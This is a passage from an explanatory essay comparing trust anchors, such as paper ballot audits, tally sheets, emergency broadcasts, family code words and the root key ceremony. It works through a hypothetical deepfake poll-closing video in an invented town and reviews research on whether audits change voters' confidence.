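| Paper ballots and hand audits (Georgia) | Who won the votes cast | State buys machines that leave paper; officials seal boxes | About two weeks | County officials, or whoever seizes the boxes | Machine prints a wrong name; someone swaps or seizes ballots | About $10 per resident for the machines |
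| Printed tally sheets (Venezuela) | Votes at each machine | Parties train witnesses | One night to a few days | Rival parties | Officials bar witnesses or withhold sheets | About 90,000 volunteers, some in danger |
| Emergency broadcasts (United States) | That an official warning exists | Government and stations install equipment | Minutes | Stations and FEMA | Intruders send false tones; an official errs | Up to about $1,000 per station a year for security |
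| Battery radio (Spain, Portugal) | What newsrooms and officials know so far | Broadcasters keep generators; households keep sets | Minutes to hours | Broadcasters | Newsrooms repeat one wrong source | About €0.09 per inhabitant a year for French long wave |
| Front-line newspapers (Ukraine) | Local notices and names | Editors, presses and donors | Days | Readers | Occupiers print under the same title | Newsprint, press time and fuel |
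| Family code word | Who is calling | Relatives agree in person | Seconds | Each relative | Someone leaks it, or nobody asks | Free |
| Saved phone number | Whether the named person made the request | Anyone who stores the number | Minutes | The person who stored it | SIM swap; no answer | Free |
| Printed promise (Sweden) | That a surrender order is false | Government posts it in peacetime | Seconds | Every household | Readers lose or disbelieve it | About 2.5 kronor per inhabitant |
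| Witnesses and originals in court | Whether a recording is what a party claims | Parties keep originals and custody records | Months to years | The parties and the court | A witness lies or errs; nobody calls the witness | Perhaps $10,000 for an expert |
| Root key ceremony | Which keys sign the internet's root zone | ICANN and volunteers | Computers check at once | ICANN staff with outside volunteers | Holders collude or cannot travel; someone breaks RSA | Four ceremonies a year |
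| Printed hash | That a file existed by a certain date | The file's owner submits it at the time | As long as it takes to find the newspaper | Libraries and readers | Someone breaks the hash function | A share of one newspaper notice |

The costs are only roughly comparable. Georgia's figure is the $107 million contract divided by about 11 million residents, and it leaves out the audits, which are cheap. Halderman's upper limit of $20 million a year for the whole country is about 13 cents per vote in a presidential election. The figures for the booklet and the expert use assumed prices. Dollar figures also leave out the most serious burden in the table, the danger to Venezuela's volunteers, who numbered about three per voting machine.

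### What the cases have in common

The fastest anchors work quickly because someone settled the question in advance. A Swede who remembers the booklet can dismiss a surrender order immediately, but the booklet doesn't help with any other lie. A court can examine almost any claim, but it takes months because it has no answer prepared. A forger is therefore most likely to succeed with a lie that nobody anticipated.

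Every anchor in the table also had to be set up before the trouble started. A hash cannot be added to a newspaper that has already been printed, and Hawaii's agency could not withdraw its missile alert promptly because it had no correction ready.

Records are harder to seize when rivals hold copies than when they sit in one official store. The FBI could take Fulton County's ballots in a day, while the raid on the Venezuelan opposition's headquarters changed nothing because other people already had the tally sheets. This works only for records that anyone may see, because extra copies of a secret make a leak more likely. Ballots are only partly suited to wide copying, which could reveal how individuals voted. Tally tapes are easier to share because they show only totals. Georgia's scanners print signed tapes, and if each party photographed them on election night, the state would have a safeguard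 close to Venezuela's at almost no expense.

Old media such as paper and radio can also be faked. British engineers imitated German stations in 1945, and the occupiers of Melitopol published a newspaper under a stolen title. The stamp on the Graceland papers looked right, but the notary's testimony exposed them as fake. An analogue record helps when people can check it against another copy or a second person's account.

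Each anchor settles a narrow question, so people who dislike the answer can dispute a related one. Three counts in Georgia agreed on who had won in 2020, and people then argued about whether the ballots had folds. Venezuela's tally sheets proved the totals but could not account for the millions of emigrants who had no chance to vote.

Checks become less reliable when people seldom use them. The cryptographers' association did not notice that a key share was missing until it needed the result, and Sweden went 57 years without reissuing its booklet. The root key ceremony has held up better, largely because it happens four times a year, so people find small mistakes when little depends on them.

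### An invented town on election day

Alder Falls is an invented American town with 9,000 registered voters and five polling places. At 2:10 p.m. on election day, a convincing video starts to circulate in which the mayor says that a derailed tank car is leaking chlorine, that everyone must leave, and that the polls are closed. The county runs the election, so the mayor cannot close the polls, but few residents know this.

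A resident can turn on a local radio station within minutes. Suppose she thinks the video is as likely to be real as fake, and that the station would air a real evacuation order within 15 minutes four times out of five. If it plays only music for those 15 minutes, the chance that the order is real falls to 0.1 divided by 0.6, or one in six. Leaving would take her an hour, but staying could kill her if the chlorine danger is real, so she may sensibly drive away and miss voting even though she believes the order is probably false.

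She could also call the town hall on the number printed on her water bill. If one voter in five does the same, four clerks who spend two minutes on each call need 15 hours to speak to them all. The county can reach poll workers much faster, needing only about ten minutes to tell all five polling places to stay open, if each chief has the county's number on paper and a code word from the training session.

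A printed promise would help voters most. The county could have put this sentence on the sample ballot it mails to every home: "Nobody can close the polls early by video, text or telephone, and if your polling place has to move, a notice on its door will say where." The resident could then leave town, find that the air is clear, and come back to vote. Without that sentence, she has to work out who controls the polls while she prepares to leave.

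Within hours, the mayor can speak on live radio and appear on the town hall steps, where people who have known her for years can see her. Firefighters can report that no train has derailed. But many people will not hear this in time. During the Iberian blackout, only about one adult in four had heard a broadcast within an hour, and in Alder Falls the phones still work, so people have less reason to look for a radio. The county's lawyers can ask a judge to keep the polls open until 10 p.m. In federal elections, anyone who votes in those extra hours must use a provisional ballot, which officials keep separate in case a higher court overturns the extension.

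Two weeks later a hand audit confirms that the winner led by 150 votes out of 5,100. But 400 people drove away and never voted. If more than 275 of them preferred the loser, the video changed the result, and no recount could show it. A court could hear from residents who stayed away, and a few states might allow a new election, but nobody can establish how all 400 would have voted that day.

The reverse case is just as serious. If the chlorine is real, some people will think the mayor's genuine video is fake and stay at home. The radio, the firefighters and the printed number would help them too, if the county sends its alert quickly. If the alert is slow, people will take the silence as a sign that the video is fake.

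### Whether checking changes minds

Even a perfect audit in Alder Falls might not convince people who suspected fraud, and the experiments on this are discouraging so far. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) told 2,000 Americans that a Democrat had won a presidential election, and told some of them that an audit had confirmed it. News of the audit alone made no measurable difference to confidence. People who also learned the size of the discrepancy became slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but no more confident that the election was secure. A discrepancy of 1% reassured them about as much as one of 0.02%.

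In a second experiment, Jaffe and his colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary counties. Publishing the audit's results raised confidence most, and withholding them lowered it most. People also preferred audits of 10% of the ballots to audits of 1%. This is a problem for risk-limiting audits, whose main advantage is that a few hundred ballots can be enough. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann, 2021) found that 105 American participants felt less confident once they knew how many ballots such an audit checks. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Jaffe's. Georgia's hand count of more than a million ballots may reassure more people than a smaller audit with the same statistical strength.

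People respond better to an explanation of how the checking works than to its results. In late 2024 researchers showed over 6,000 Americans a one-page visual summary of either a real jurisdiction's election audit or recycling. According to The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, every version of the audit summary raised confidence, and a step-by-step account of the process raised it more than the results did. In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) tested two formats on 2,439 Florida voters, a county's written audit report and a website that lets people browse ballot images. They concluded that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the format matters.

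In the 2024 experiment, people's confidence rose in the jurisdiction whose audit they had read about, but not in their own county or state, or in the country. *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 4,538 people who watched Stephen Richer, a former election official in Maricopa County, Arizona, explain its safeguards. Trust in Maricopa's count rose by about 0.27 on a four-point scale, while trust in elections elsewhere hardly changed. A television interview worked as well as a studio advertisement with the same script, which could help counties that can't afford advertising. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

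The gains also fade. In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people an official video on election security, a video of Trump alleging fraud, or both. Trust rose even among those who saw the official video and then Trump's, but a week later the researchers found no effect from any of the videos.

Supporters of the losing side are the hardest people to convince of an election result. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run shortly before the 2022 midterms. Among Republicans, 32.5% of those who read an unrelated text accepted that Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 43.8% of those who read statements by Republican judges and officials rejecting the fraud claims, and 38.5% of those who read how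 officials secure elections. By December the effect of the Republican statements was too small to detect, while the description of safeguards still somewhat reduced belief in fraud. Warning some participants that others would try to mislead them helped them tell true claims from false ones, but the description of safeguards measurably raised confidence only when it came without the warning.

These results come from people whom researchers paid for their attention. A 2024 trial in Houston tested the same idea on people who had not agreed to listen. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that Thad Kousser and colleagues studied about 148,000 voters whom a computer model had picked as conservatives likely to distrust elections. From late September, roughly half received videos, texts, television spots, display advertisements and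 postcards about how Texas protects its elections. A survey of about 6,400 voters a month later found no rise in general confidence, though trust in postal voting may have risen a little. By contrast, an earlier survey experiment with a message about Texas elections had raised trust by about 0.21 on a four-point scale.

The campaign may have failed because sceptics rejected the message or because they threw the postcards away. Carey's experiment favours the second explanation, since the views of Trump supporters and people who already believed in fraud changed more than others' when they read the material. The main obstacle would then be getting sceptics to read the postcards, although those in Houston may have been more determined than people who join survey panels.

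Reassuring voters can also lower turnout. Cao and Athey (2024) ran a field experiment with 14,000 registered voters in the two weeks before a midterm election. Their intervention raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, mostly among moderate Republicans, who perhaps felt less need to vote.

Telling voters early that election results will be late is a cheap measure that resembles an advance commitment. In an experiment with 10,000 Americans, a brief message of this kind from officials helped preserve trust when results were delayed, according to UC San Diego's *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication*.

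### Whom Americans trust

Winning or losing an election changes people's confidence in elections far more than any audit summary does. States United's *Survey* covered the same 1,222 Americans before and after the November 2026 midterms, which Democrats won. The share of Democrats who were confident that elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. In simulated elections run by Clark (2021), losing lowered people's confidence, and a message from a party figure that the system was unfair lowered it more.

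The losing side's doubts in 2026 were milder than this might suggest. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 7,692 voters in which 81% of those who backed Republican candidates were confident that their own vote was counted accurately. *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026) reports that 63% of Republican voters thought the elections were run well nationally, compared with 97% of Democratic voters. Only 44% of the Republican voters trusted the national count of mail ballots, but 76% trusted the count of ballots from polling places. Pew finished interviewing on 15 November, before Georgia's counties had finished their hand audits, so the survey could not measure whether those audits reassured anyone.

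Georgia's auditors check both kinds of ballot in the same way, so the gap between 76% and 44% probably reflects doubts about who filled in the mail ballots, which a hand count cannot settle. Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026) reports that 37% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats said in April 2026 that American elections do at least somewhat well at keeping ineligible people from voting.

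Confidence in elections also depends on who is in power. Pew found that 75% of Republicans expected a fair election in April 2020, when Trump was president, but only 46% did in 2022, under Biden. The share of Democrats rose from 46% to 81% over the same period. By July 2026 the parties had nearly converged, at 55% and 58%, mainly because fewer Democrats expected a fair election.

National institutions fare worst. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 13% of Americans put a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about elections and politics, down from 22% in 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% trust government certification of election results that strongly, down from 40%. These figures do not contradict Pew's, which also count people who are only "somewhat" confident. Semafor's *Americans’ trust in govt nears five-decade low, poll finds* (2025) reports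 that 32% trusted Congress and 49% trusted the judiciary in Gallup's 2025 polling, but Gallup found that solid majorities still trusted their state and local governments.

Trust in local election officials is higher, though it has slipped. In March 2026, two-thirds of Americans were confident that their state or local government would run a fair election, 10 points fewer than just before the 2024 election (Loffman, 2026, *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows*). In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, about seven in ten adults had at least some trust in local news organisations, compared with fewer than six in ten for national ones. An anchor held by a county clerk or a local station therefore starts with more public trust than one that depends on Washington. This may matter less for tornado warnings, since none of these polls asked about them.

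### When people reject the holder

Wihbey argues that technical fixes are futile unless the institutions behind them regain their standing, and a good deal of evidence supports him. In October 2026 Dolly Parton's sister Stella wrote on Facebook that a voting machine in Nashville had recorded her choice wrongly three times. *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that Tennessee officials found no evidence of vote switching and thought she had probably kept touching the wrong part of the screen. Anyone who already distrusted those officials had no reason to believe them. The Houston campaign had the same problem on a larger scale, because its postcards told people who doubted public officials how those officials enforce the law.

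An anchor can still be useful without convincing the most determined sceptics. Associated Press reporters and Carter Center observers used Venezuela's sheets to reach conclusions that governments then acted on. Judges decide disputes on evidence whether or not the losing party's supporters accept it. In May 2026, Americans across the political spectrum said they trusted courts to judge election fraud claims fairly, according to States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections*. Undecided people also seem to be reachable, since independents responded more to the audit summaries than members of either party did. Audits also catch mistakes that nobody had complained about, such as the misread sales tax votes in Candler County, which makes them worth paying for even if they don't change public opinion.

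An anchor is still of little practical use when judges and soldiers side with the loser, as they did in Venezuela.

In less extreme cases, the best response to distrust is probably to change who holds the anchor. Republicans in Carey's experiment believed Republican officials more than a description of the safeguards. A neutral auditor will not suit everyone. In Jaffe's experiment, Republicans and independents preferred an outside contractor, while Democrats trusted contractors less, after the Cyber Ninjas review in Arizona. A party that distrusts the county clerk may still believe its own witness if she was in the room and took home a copy.
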